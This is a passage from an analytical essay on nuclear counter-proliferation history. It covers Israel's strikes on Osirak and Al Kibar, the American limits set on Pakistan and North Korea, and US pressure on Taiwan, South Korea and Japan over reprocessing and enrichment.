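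Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the NPT, saying "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins, which made Iraq look less dangerous. Meanwhile, Iraq displaced its whole programme from a reactor that outsiders had watched every day to buildings that they didn't know about and never visited. Soviet intelligence officers advised Iraq on disguising and dispersing its plants.

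The Israeli attack also weakened Iraq's reason for stopping short of a bomb. As in the previous section's invented example, restraint is no longer worthwhile once a state thinks it likely enough to be attacked anyway, and Iraq had just been attacked over a reactor that had never run. Saddam's remark to Jafar suggests that he drew the same conclusion, though Jafar is the only witness to the remark and had his own reasons for presenting the bomb as a defensive project.

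### Whether the raid slowed Iraq or spurred it

For many years the common view in Washington was that the raid had worked. Dick Cheney, who was defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the American job easier. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argued more modestly that it set Iraq back just long enough that Saddam had no bomb when the Gulf War began, and that the inspections and sanctions that followed kept him from ever getting one.

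Jeremy Tamsett made the most detailed version of this case in 2004. He argued that destroying Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which meant finding equipment and materials abroad and solving engineering problems that it still hadn't solved by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of this, agreeing that the new route was harder and slower. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) similarly called the raid a significant setback, though one that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

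Reiter replies that there was little to delay. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. If Iraq had tried to make plutonium there, inspectors or technicians would probably have noticed, and France would have cut off the fuel. By 1991 Iraq's scientists also had not worked out several parts of the weapon that they would have needed whether the core was uranium or plutonium, and the raid did not cause those problems. Reiter therefore thinks Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had left Osirak alone.

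I find this convincing about 1991 but less so about the years after it.

The argument depends on France continuing to monitor the reactor, but Iraq had agreed to admit French technicians only until 1989. Iraq could have run the reactor lawfully through the 1980s, trained its scientists on it, and waited for the technicians to leave. France would still have controlled the fuel, though, and might by then have been supplying low-enriched Caramel fuel.

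The discoveries after the Gulf War settle part of the dispute, because they show that the raid did not end Iraq's pursuit of the bomb. UN inspectors found a large clandestine enrichment programme that IAEA safeguards had missed. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, they needed many years and repeated reassessments to uncover its main parts. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 centrifuges. Jafar estimated that the plant would have been ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two by 1995.

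After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme that relied on the French fuel, which Israel's bombs had not destroyed. It planned to combine the 12 kg delivered in 1980 with about 14 kg of other uranium already enriched to 80 percent. Together they contained roughly 22 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than a significant quantity. Some inspectors thought Iraq might have had a device by mid-1991, but Reiter considers this unlikely because too many technical tasks remained.

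The inspectors' findings from 1991 can't show what Iraq would have done without the raid. Saddam was already at war with Iran and wanted to match Israel, so he might have ordered a secret programme anyway, perhaps after inspectors had frustrated him at Osirak. The witnesses are also predictably biased. Scientists who served the regime tend to blame Israel for the weapons programme, while Hamza has said Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid.

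The raid probably made it harder for Iraq to build a bomb, but also made Iraq much more determined to build one. Any delay mattered only because Saddam later invaded Kuwait, which nobody in Israel could have counted on in 1981. Fields thinks that without the invasion, Iraq could well have been able to build a weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s.

### Syria's hidden reactor

Syria built its reactor at a remote site in the east of the country, known as Al Kibar or Dair Alzour. Construction began in 2001 and was nearly complete by 2007, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the design resembled the gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor at Yongbyon that makes North Korea's plutonium. France had refused to sell Iraq a reactor of this general type. The United States said that North Korea had helped build the Syrian reactor. Syria denied having a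 secret nuclear programme and never declared the building to the IAEA.

Israel showed the United States its evidence in the spring of 2007, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium or any work on warheads. Vice-President Cheney argued for an American strike, but Bush refused and proposed diplomacy instead. He wrote in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said there was a weapons programme.

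The two governments broadly agreed about what the building was but disagreed about whether a reactor alone justified an attack. A state facing more than one potential enforcer has to stay below the lowest threshold for intervention, and Israel's was lower. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

Israel said almost nothing about the 2007 raid in Syria and did not officially acknowledge it until March 2018. Israeli officials thought that President Bashar al-Assad would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. Assad also played down the raid, saying that the target was an unused military building. Satellite images described in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010) show that Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October 2007.

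The IAEA received information about the suspected reactor only in April 2008, seven months after the raid, and its inspectors first visited the site that June. They found particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*), then stopped cooperating. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and on 9 June its Board of Governors reported Syria to the Security Council. The IAEA (2012) could not reach a conclusion about three other sites that it suspected were connected to the reactor.

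Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised inspectors access. In 2025 the IAEA reported that samples from one of the three sites contained particles of processed natural uranium. The finding makes a link between that site and the reactor more plausible, but it doesn't establish that Syria was working on a weapon.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

No Syrian leader has explained why Syria did not rebuild its reactor. The most likely reason is that it lacked the means. Braut-Hegghammer proposes in a policy brief that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find starting again too expensive and may struggle to find another supplier. A state that is partway to producing its own fissile material might rebuild or give up, because rebuilding is expensive but the attack has given it a new reason to want a deterrent.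 A state that can already produce the material may speed up its programme.

Syria fits the description of an early programme. It appears to have depended on North Korea for the reactor, and it had far less oil money and far fewer scientists than Iraq. Israel had also shown that it could find a secret site. From 2008 inspectors were asking about Syria's other buildings, and from 2011 the country was in a civil war. The war can't explain why Syria didn't start again in the first three years after the bombing, but that may have been too little time for a poor country to do so.

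Iraq never rebuilt its reactor either. Unlike Syria, it had the people and money to try something else, and a leader willing to commit both during a war.

| | Osirak | Al Kibar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal status | Declared and under IAEA safeguards | Undeclared |
| Supplier | France | North Korea, according to the United States |
| Suitability for making plutonium | Poor | Good |
| Stage when bombed | One to three months from start-up, by Israel's account | Virtually complete |
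| Israel's response afterwards | Public defence and a general warning | Official silence until 2018 |
| What the target did next | Began a secret enrichment programme | No known attempt to rebuild |

### What other states could learn from the raids

Israel struck both reactors shortly before they could start running. The trigger seems to have been the completion of a reactor that an enemy could use to make plutonium. That point is far below any legal limit and far below Levite and Dalton's threshold. By most of the estimates for Osirak, Iraq was more than two years away from a device, which makes it only latent on their scale.

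Two raids by one country are weak evidence for a rule, but the wider record doesn't contradict it. The Belfer Center brief counts only three precise attacks on nuclear sites up to 2011, excluding those that were part of a larger war between the two sides or a sabotage campaign against scientists and equipment.

The three cases are Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942 and 1943. The Norwegian attacks were part of a larger war but focused on a single plant. In all three cases, the attackers struck an enemy they suspected of developing the option to build a bomb, rather than one about to finish a bomb. Bas and Coe's model, in which the enforcer tolerates early work and attacks late, doesn't fit either Israeli raid well.

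The raids gave other governments little reason to think that inspections would protect them. Iraq had let the IAEA and the French into Osirak, and Israel bombed it anyway. Syria hid its reactor and was able to build for six years before Israel bombed it. Iraq's enrichment programme stayed largely hidden for ten years, until the war over Kuwait ended it. The outcomes probably differed because of what each state was hiding. A reactor is one large building that takes years to construct and has an identifiable start-up date, so an attacker knows where to aim and how long it can wait. Centrifuge work can be spread across many smaller buildings, and it has no comparable date after which an attacker would rule out bombing.

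Reiter writes that Iraq, North Korea and Iran all took this lesson from Osirak and began to disperse and conceal their facilities. Fear of an Israeli attack only partly explains this, especially in North Korea, but it gave any government on bad terms with Israel a reason to enrich uranium rather than build reactors, and to keep its facilities undeclared. Israel also learned that it could attack without serious consequences. Farley, in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, argues that the international condemnation of 1981 had little lasting effect and that the raid became respectable over time.

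Neither raid showed other states how far a nuclear programme could go before Israel attacked it. Begin's pledge covered "an enemy" developing weapons of mass destruction, but it did not mention reactors, amounts of plutonium or enrichment levels. A government that wanted to stay just below Israel's threshold would have had to guess where it was, and Israel's silence after the Syrian raid gave no further guidance.

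## Limits declared and not enforced on Pakistan and North Korea

Israel bombed two reactors without announcing beforehand what would provoke an attack. The United States, by contrast, told Pakistan and North Korea what its limits were, and gave Pakistan an exact percentage for uranium enrichment. For years it did little when they exceeded those limits, and both countries now have nuclear weapons.

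### Reagan's letter to Zia

Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the limits on its programme came from Washington, and the main penalty was the loss of American aid. President Jimmy Carter imposed that penalty in 1979, after the United States discovered an enrichment plant at Kahuta. He used the Symington Amendment, a 1976 law barring aid to non-NPT countries that started enriching uranium for weapons. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the channel for American aid to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration and Congress waived the amendment for five years (National Security Archive, *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions*, 2013). Congress kept some conditions, including an end to aid if Pakistan tested a weapon.

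Reagan then set limits of his own. In July 1982 he sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to meet secretly with Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Walters told Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistani efforts to obtain weapons technology. Later that year Reagan warned Zia that the United States would end aid if Pakistan took certain steps, including assembling or testing a nuclear device, extracting plutonium without safeguards, or passing sensitive technology to others.

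In the summer of 1984 Zia himself set the enrichment limit, telling the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, the level of reactor fuel. The US government wanted this in writing. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reproduces the memos in which officials argued over what to threaten if Zia broke his word. The Pentagon wanted to warn only of "the gravest impact". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), then a separate US agency, wanted to say that aid would end. Its director, Kenneth Adelman, told Reagan that vague language might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if he began to stockpile weapons. Adelman thought Zia would be wrong, because Congress would "move overwhelmingly to end aid".

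Reagan took the State Department's softer approach. In his letter of 12 September 1984, he thanked Zia for the assurance and wrote that enrichment above 5 percent "would have the same significance" as the steps he had warned about before. He did not say he would cut off aid, and Hinton's draft talking points mentioned no penalty either. The talking points warned that India would probably attack Pakistan's programme at some point, and offered to help deter such an attack if Pakistan moved towards accepting inspections. Burr could not establish whether Hinton ever made the offer. If he did, the United States was offering to protect the programme from a state that might have stopped it by force, while asking Pakistan to limit it.

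Zia replied in November that Pakistan had "no intention whatsoever" of making a nuclear device, but he didn't mention the 5 percent limit. A senior State Department official, Michael Armacost, still thought Zia's earlier promise had left the United States "in good shape". John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, noted on a memo that he had tried to "disabuse him of this warm feeling".

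Pakistan could have kept to the limit and still done most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium, though it would have been months rather than days from having enough for a bomb. The United States also had no inspectors at Kahuta and could check compliance only through intelligence.

### Past 5 percent

In May 1986 Stephen Solarz, a Democratic congressman, went to Pakistan and told Zia that American intelligence pointed to weapons-grade enrichment at Kahuta. Zia's officials denied it and refused any independent check, saying it would violate Pakistan's sovereignty. By August 1987 the administration was making the same accusation, and Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium to above 90 percent. Zia laughed this off and said that the United States "will have to accept my word".

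Armacost had come because American customs agents had arrested a Pakistani named Arshed Pervez in July 1987 for trying to buy beryllium and a special steel used in centrifuges. Solarz had written a law requiring the president to cut off aid to any government that tried to smuggle nuclear goods out of the United States for a weapon. A jury convicted Pervez on 17 December 1987. The State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the smuggling network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding". In January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz law and waived it at the same time.

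The reason was Afghanistan. State Department officials prepared to tell Congress that punishing Pakistan would weaken Reagan's hand with the Soviets at "a critical stage". British and Australian diplomats in Pakistan also thought that if the aid stopped, the country would seek an accommodation on Afghanistan, presumably with Moscow. An enforcer that depends on its target loses the target's help when it imposes a punishment, in addition to the effort of imposing it.

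The size of the penalty may have mattered too. Congressman James Leach complained that the Solarz law left the president so little room that a waiver on security grounds was "virtually inevitable". He suggested a partial cut in aid instead. His point is a good argument for graduated penalties, but it doesn't fully explain what happened, because the administration turned down smaller ones too. Adelman proposed delaying the paperwork for aid by a month or two. His colleague Norman Wulf proposed in a memo that some equipment, such as AWACS radar aircraft, be withheld until Pakistan cut its enrichment, and someone wrote "NO" beside that paragraph.

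So Adelman was wrong about Congress, at least for the 1980s. Aid continued despite the broken promise, as Zia had good reason to expect.

### The Pressler Amendment

Congress had meanwhile set its own limit. Under the Pressler Amendment, which Reagan signed on 8 August 1985, the United States could give Pakistan aid or military equipment only if the president certified each year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would "reduce significantly the risk" of its possessing one.

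The Pressler amendment replaced a tougher draft by Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn, which would also have required the president to certify that Pakistan was not developing a device. No president could honestly have certified that in 1985. The final version dropped that requirement but still required certification that Pakistan did not have a device. *The correct narrative on Pressler*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, argues that the amendment, read carefully, favoured continued aid. The president also had to certify that aid would reduce the risk of Pakistan getting a device, but this was a matter of judgement, and a president who believed that aid bought influence could always certify it. Reagan did, telling Congress in 1987 that aid was the most effective means of dissuading Pakistan from getting a device.

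The remaining limit depended on the word "possess", and Congress did not define the point at which a collection of parts becomes a device. Reagan certified on 27 October 1986 that Pakistan did not possess one, although his administration had intelligence, which officials considered reliable, of dramatic progress towards a weapon. *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a press report preserved in CIA files, quotes an official cautioning that the certification did not imply "any U.S. approval" of the programme. In March 1987 Zia told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. Reagan certified again that December, on the day of the Pervez verdict, and a third time in November 1988, which opened the way for $621 million in aid for the 1990 fiscal year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *What Bush Should Tell Pakistan's Bhutto*. President George H. W. Bush certified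 in 1989. Some officials later conceded that they knew by then that Pakistan had probably crossed several of the earlier limits.

The declassified papers describe Pakistan acquiring everything a weapon needs. In November 1984, Glenn told the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission that Pakistan was copying Israel, developing weapons but "stopping short of testing". American officials knew of design work and of attempts to buy triggering equipment, and by 1987 they also knew of the weapons-grade uranium. All of this was consistent with the certificate as long as nobody had put the parts together.

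In October 1990 Bush did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, so aid stopped. The United States also held back 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. They were still undelivered five years later, according to the Congressional Record (1995).

Two things had changed by then. American intelligence had evidence that Pakistan had shaped uranium metal into bomb cores, and the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. These changes came so close together that nobody can say for certain whether the United States acted because Pakistan had crossed the legal limit or because it no longer needed Pakistan. Pakistani politicians have generally believed the second explanation. If they are right, the end of a war that Pakistan couldn't prolong indefinitely triggered the decision, rather than any stage of weapon-building.

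The cut-off had a limited effect. In February 1992 Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shahryar Khan, said publicly that the country had the components of a nuclear device, including cores, and that it had frozen production of cores and highly enriched uranium. Pakistan kept what it had already made. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own 17 days later.

### Why Pakistan left its weapons in pieces

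Levite and Dalton report that by the early 1990s Pakistan was making weapons but storing the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles separately. This looks like a response to the word "possess" in the law, which cut off aid only for an assembled device. Reagan's 1982 warning had also named assembly. Separate storage is what we would expect from a government that wanted both the bomb and the aid.

But India also kept its weapons unassembled in the 1990s, and no law like Pressler's applied to India. The dates don't fit well either, because Pakistan was still storing the parts separately after 1990, when it had already lost the aid it was supposedly protecting. It may have hoped to get the aid back, and the undelivered F-16s gave it a reason to avoid anything that would rule out a settlement. Still, Pakistan must have had other motives too.

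Several reasons for separate storage are plausible. It guards against theft, accidents and unauthorised use, which would matter to an army that kept the programme under its own control. It also avoids giving a rival an obvious reason to build faster or to attack. An Indian attack was a real concern. A CIA official warned in August 1984 that an Indian strike was "a near-term possibility", and India and Pakistan agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Separate storage also weakens deterrence only slightly. Levite and Dalton quote a remark attributed to Israeli leaders that a bomb believed to be "only a screwdriver away" deters nearly as well as one on display.

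The wording therefore probably affected how the programme looked more than how far it went. A September 1985 CIA assessment, as described by the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder, found that Zia and the Pakistani public were deeply committed to a nuclear capability as security against India. The law required Pakistan to give up only final assembly, which it could do without losing much because assembly would take hours or days.

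Historians disagree about how hard Washington tried to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb. In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) find that it tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan and, when that failed, tried to prevent tests and further weapons work. This contradicts the common view that it did little. Rabinowitz's *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* (2014) describes the fallback as a set of informal deals in which the United States tolerated a friendly country's programme as long as the country did not test. Thomas Cavanna, also working from declassified archives, argues that American leaders put preventing proliferation second whenever it conflicted with other goals in South Asia, and that they inadvertently encouraged proliferation.

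The history of the 5 percent limit supports Cavanna. Pakistan did not test before 1998, which fits Rabinowitz and Miller better, since for much of that time a test would have automatically ended aid. But Pakistan also had little reason to test while India was not testing, which weakens this evidence. The limit on passing technology to others also failed. The National Security Archive notes that A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Kahuta, ran a supply network that spread nuclear weapons technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. American officials uncovered the network's full reach only between 2002 and 2004.

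### North Korea and the 1994 crisis

Unlike Pakistan, North Korea joined the NPT, in 1985. It started a small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and put off accepting inspections until 1992. That year it also signed a declaration with South Korea in which both promised to have no reprocessing or enrichment plants, although North Korea already had a large reprocessing plant at Yongbyon.

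North Korea said that it had extracted less than 100 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion, but the IAEA inspectors' samples soon suggested several rounds of extraction. After the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. American negotiators persuaded it to suspend the withdrawal in June, one day before the three months' notice ran out. That November President Bill Clinton said on television that North Korea could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb.

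In May 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. They contained perhaps 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, which is at least three significant quantities and, by American estimates, enough for about five weapons. The Clinton administration signalled that it would not accept reprocessing of this fuel. It prepared to ask the UN for sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. William Perry, the defense secretary, had a plan drawn up for bombing Yongbyon. On 16 June Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements for South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme.

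The result was the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor them. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, of a type less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until they were running. The fuel rods stayed sealed in storage for eight years.

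This is the longest period in which North Korea stayed below an announced limit. North Korea faced a believable threat and had a generous offer, and inspectors could see whether it was complying. No one can separate the effects of the threat and the offer, because both were in place when Kim agreed to the freeze.

### How the freeze ended

Inspectors at Yongbyon could verify that nobody was making plutonium there, but they could not see centrifuges elsewhere. During the freeze North Korea acquired enrichment technology, some of it from Khan's network, so a programme Washington had failed to restrain in Pakistan helped undermine its agreement with North Korea. Historians still argue about how far North Korea's effort shifted from plutonium to enrichment. In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials about enrichment, and his delegation believed they had admitted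 it. North Korea later denied making any such admission. By 2007 American intelligence officials said they had only moderate confidence that a production-scale programme existed. North Korea removed most doubts in 2010, when it showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant.

North Korea had complaints too. The new reactors were years late, with the first concrete poured only in August 2002, and George W. Bush had included the country in an "axis of evil" that January. After Kelly's visit, the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. By the end of 2003 it said it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods.

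In 1994 the United States had come close to war over that same fuel. In 2003, as the Bush administration prepared to invade Iraq, the president's advisers mostly avoided naming a new limit. The IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council, which expressed concern but imposed no penalties. Six-country talks began in August. In February 2005 North Korea declared that it had made nuclear weapons. In early October 2006 the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, said that it could have a future or nuclear weapons but not both, and on 9 October North Korea tested one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Do Unto Others* (2013) called it the only state that had violated the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons.

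The explosion was small, under a kiloton. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but by February 2007 the United States was again offering fuel oil in return for a shutdown at Yongbyon. On the day of the test, Bush had also announced a different limit, warning that he would hold North Korea fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. The following spring, Israel showed him its evidence of a reactor in Syria that North Korea had helped with. That help had begun before his warning, which gave him a reason not to treat it as a violation. In 2008 he removed North Korea from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism.

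### Why nobody bombed Yongbyon

Seoul is about 50 km from the border, and much of the city is within range of North Korean artillery. In May 1994 American commanders told Clinton that a war might cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months, not counting civilians. North Korea could threaten losses on this scale before it had any nuclear weapon.

Bas and Coe's model gives a sense of how much such costs matter. Suppose again that a bomb would cut the enforcer's chance of winning a war from 90 to 60 percent, that war costs the state 3 percent of the stakes a year, and that δ is 0.9. The enforcer's own yearly cost then determines how likely the bomb must be before it attacks:

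| Cost of war to the enforcer, per year | Chance of a bomb within the year at which it attacks |
| --- | --- |
| 3 percent of the stakes | above 6 percent |
| 15 percent | above 23 percent |
| 20 percent | above 48 percent |
| 24 percent | it never attacks |

In the last row, the enforcer would stay at peace even if it knew the state would finish the bomb that year. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a state with enough conventional artillery can make an enforcer's announced limit meaningless without hiding anything.

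The targets were also uncertain. In 1994 American planners knew where the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the unloaded fuel were, and Perry thought a strike could destroy them. They did not know where North Korea kept any plutonium it had extracted earlier, which the CIA thought might be enough for one or two bombs. After the rods left their storage pond in 2003, planners could no longer be sure that a strike on Yongbyon would destroy most of the plutonium. Enrichment made the problem worse. South Korea said in September 2025 that the North had four enrichment facilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/25/25* (2025).

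China was the remaining obstacle. It has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961 and supplies much of North Korea's food and fuel. It did not want a war on its border or the North Korean state to collapse, and it had a veto in the Security Council. It voted for the 2006 sanctions only after the other members agreed to leave out any authority to use force.

### When restraint lasted

Comparing the limits with one another is more informative than asking whether American threats worked in general.

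| Limit | Penalty the target could expect | What the target did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan: enrichment above 5 percent | None stated, and Washington needed Pakistan | Passed it within about three years |
| Pakistan: possessing a device | Automatic end to aid | Made the parts and left them unassembled |
| North Korea: reprocessing the 1994 fuel | Sanctions and perhaps an attack, with a reward for stopping | Stopped for eight years |
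| North Korea: reprocessing the same fuel in 2003 | Unclear | Went ahead within months |

Both governments held back only where they had something definite to lose. The United States cut off Pakistan's aid six years after Reagan's letter, but by then Pakistan had the material. A late penalty can't restore the position the limit was meant to protect. It can only stop the state from going further, as seems to have happened with Pakistan's freeze in the early 1990s.

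A state that passes one limit without punishment also has reason to doubt that the next will be enforced. North Korea left the treaty, reprocessed the fuel and declared itself armed in just over two years, and each time other governments responded with concern and more talks. Levite and Dalton suggest that Kim Jong Il expected staying at the threshold to be about as harmful and risky as having the bomb. If so, he had no reason to stop there. North Korea was already under sanctions and already had its artillery, so a finished weapon added protection and brought little further harm. Some Iranians have since drawn conclusions from the fact that nobody attacked North Korea.

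Pakistan's case is different because the Pressler Amendment carried a penalty, which Bush eventually imposed. But Pakistan could satisfy the amendment's wording with a step that hardly slowed its programme. Worse, the yearly certificate gave the administration a reason to define possession of a bomb narrowly. Admitting that Pakistan had only to assemble one would have meant losing an ally in the Afghan war and explaining why the president had signed the year before.

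## Limits set by an ally on Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Pakistan could exceed American limits in the 1980s because Washington needed its help. Taiwan and South Korea were in a weaker position because each relied on the United States for protection against a hostile neighbour and for fuel for its power reactors. The United States stopped weapons work in both without bombing either country. In 1977 it also tried to stop Japan from extracting plutonium, but gave way.

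### Taiwan's promises of 1976 and 1977

Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada in the late 1960s, the same model as the one that supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 test. American intelligence analysts estimated in 1972 that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, according to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). They thought Taiwan was hedging. They believed it intended to develop the capability to make and test a device, but doubted it would do either, since that might provoke China and alienate the United States.

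Taiwan still needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. It approached Belgian and French companies in 1973, and when American officials objected, the foreign minister said that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. By September 1976 the State Department had what it called conclusive evidence that Taiwan's Institute for Nuclear Energy Research was secretly trying again to acquire reprocessing technology. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo publicly promised that Taiwan would not acquire it, but within months the Americans learned that the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing.

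The evidence came from several sources. American embassies in Europe reported on the companies Taiwan was talking to. IAEA inspectors found suspicious work at the institute in 1976, and American experts inspected it in January 1977. Soon afterwards someone, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American official about an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards didn't cover. Spent fuel could have left through it unnoticed, though no inspector had found any missing.

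In March 1977 Jimmy Carter's administration demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and end all work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water. Taiwan also had to avoid anything that Washington, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive. This last demand was much harder to get around than the Pressler Amendment's ban on possessing a device, because Washington could extend it to any new activity. Chiang gave in. Taiwan closed the laboratory that worried the Americans most and shut down the reactor, telling most of the institute's staff that the shutdown was for routine maintenance.

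Washington also objected to Chiang's public statements that Taiwan had the capability to build nuclear weapons but did not intend to use it. After the American ambassador complained, one of Chiang's ministers reported that Chiang had agreed to stop making them. The capability was less useful for deterring China if Taiwan could not mention it.

The agreement didn't end American suspicions. In 1978 visiting experts found signs of a secret enrichment programme at a military research institute. Chiang, by then president, complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and gave another written promise.

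### The second programme and the shutdown of 1988

In January 1979 the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan to recognise Beijing, and gave notice that it would end their defence treaty. That month a senior Taiwanese official argued at a symposium that Taiwan should develop nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer".

The work had resumed by the 1980s. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute in 1985 to become capable of producing weapons within three to six months. Taiwan's military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack for no longer than that. Levite and Dalton use the same three-to-six-month period to define a threshold state, so this is an unusually clear case of a government choosing the threshold as its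 goal.

Much of Taiwan's programme was work that IAEA inspectors do not routinely check. Taiwan decided early on not to conduct a full nuclear test, and relied on computer simulations and experiments with high explosives. It also secretly began building a reprocessing plant. This was displacement, since inspectors were watching the reactor and its fuel.

In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States. He was a CIA informant (Cheung, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*), so Washington presumably knew about some of the work before he left. American officials then made Taiwan permanently shut the reactor and disable the plant, which had not yet separated any plutonium. Workers filled the plant with concrete.

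The timing seems to have depended more on politics than on technical progress. The Institute for Science and International Security writes that Ronald Reagan's administration acted because Chiang was dying and US officials feared that Hau would seize power and order nuclear weapons to be built. If that is right, the trigger was a change in who might control the capability, which Taiwan could not have avoided by adjusting its programme.

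Taiwan gave in because it stood to lose American arms, goods for its civil industries and enriched uranium for its power reactors. It did so even though its conflict with China was no closer to a settlement and it didn't fully trust the United States to protect it. The Institute for Science and International Security concludes that a powerful ally may have more leverage than it realises. However, Taiwan broke or bent several promises between 1973 and 1988, so the leverage worked only as long as the Americans kept checking.

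### South Korea's French plant and its laboratory experiments

South Korea's ruler, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressed both France and Park, and warned Park that he was risking American loans for power reactors and possibly the alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the French plant in January 1976.

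South Korea came under suspicion again in 2004. Shortly after accepting the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the government disclosed that its scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had enriched some of the uranium to as much as 77 percent, but had made only about 0.2 grams, less than a hundred-thousandth of a significant quantity. The government said it hadn't authorised the work. The IAEA's Board of Governors expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council, though it later reported Syria. Unlike Syria, South Korea had come forward itself and let inspectors in. It was also a friendly democracy, so the Board could treat its laboratory experiments as a lapse. It is hard to tell how much each of these mattered.

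Enrichment and reprocessing were still the main dispute when the United States and South Korea came to renew their 1974 nuclear cooperation agreement, which was due to expire in March 2014. According to the Carnegie Endowment, negotiators extended it by two years because they could not agree on terms and a lapse would have disrupted nuclear trade. The new agreement, reached in 2015, still did not specifically permit the advanced processing that South Korea wanted.

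### The 1977 bargain over Tokai

Japan had built a reprocessing plant at Tokai and was about to start it when Carter took office in 1977. Carter wanted to stop the spread of plutonium, and most of the fuel Japan planned to reprocess came from the United States, which gave him a say in whether Japan could reprocess it. That February, according to The Japan Times (2013), an American official told a Japanese diplomat that plutonium from power reactors could be used in weapons.

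The new American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, warned Carter that blocking the plant would harm relations with Japan. In July, *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) reported that Mansfield considered the plant the most critical issue between the two countries. Japan was desperate for nuclear power. It imported 75 percent of its energy from the oil states of the Middle East, according to the State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*.

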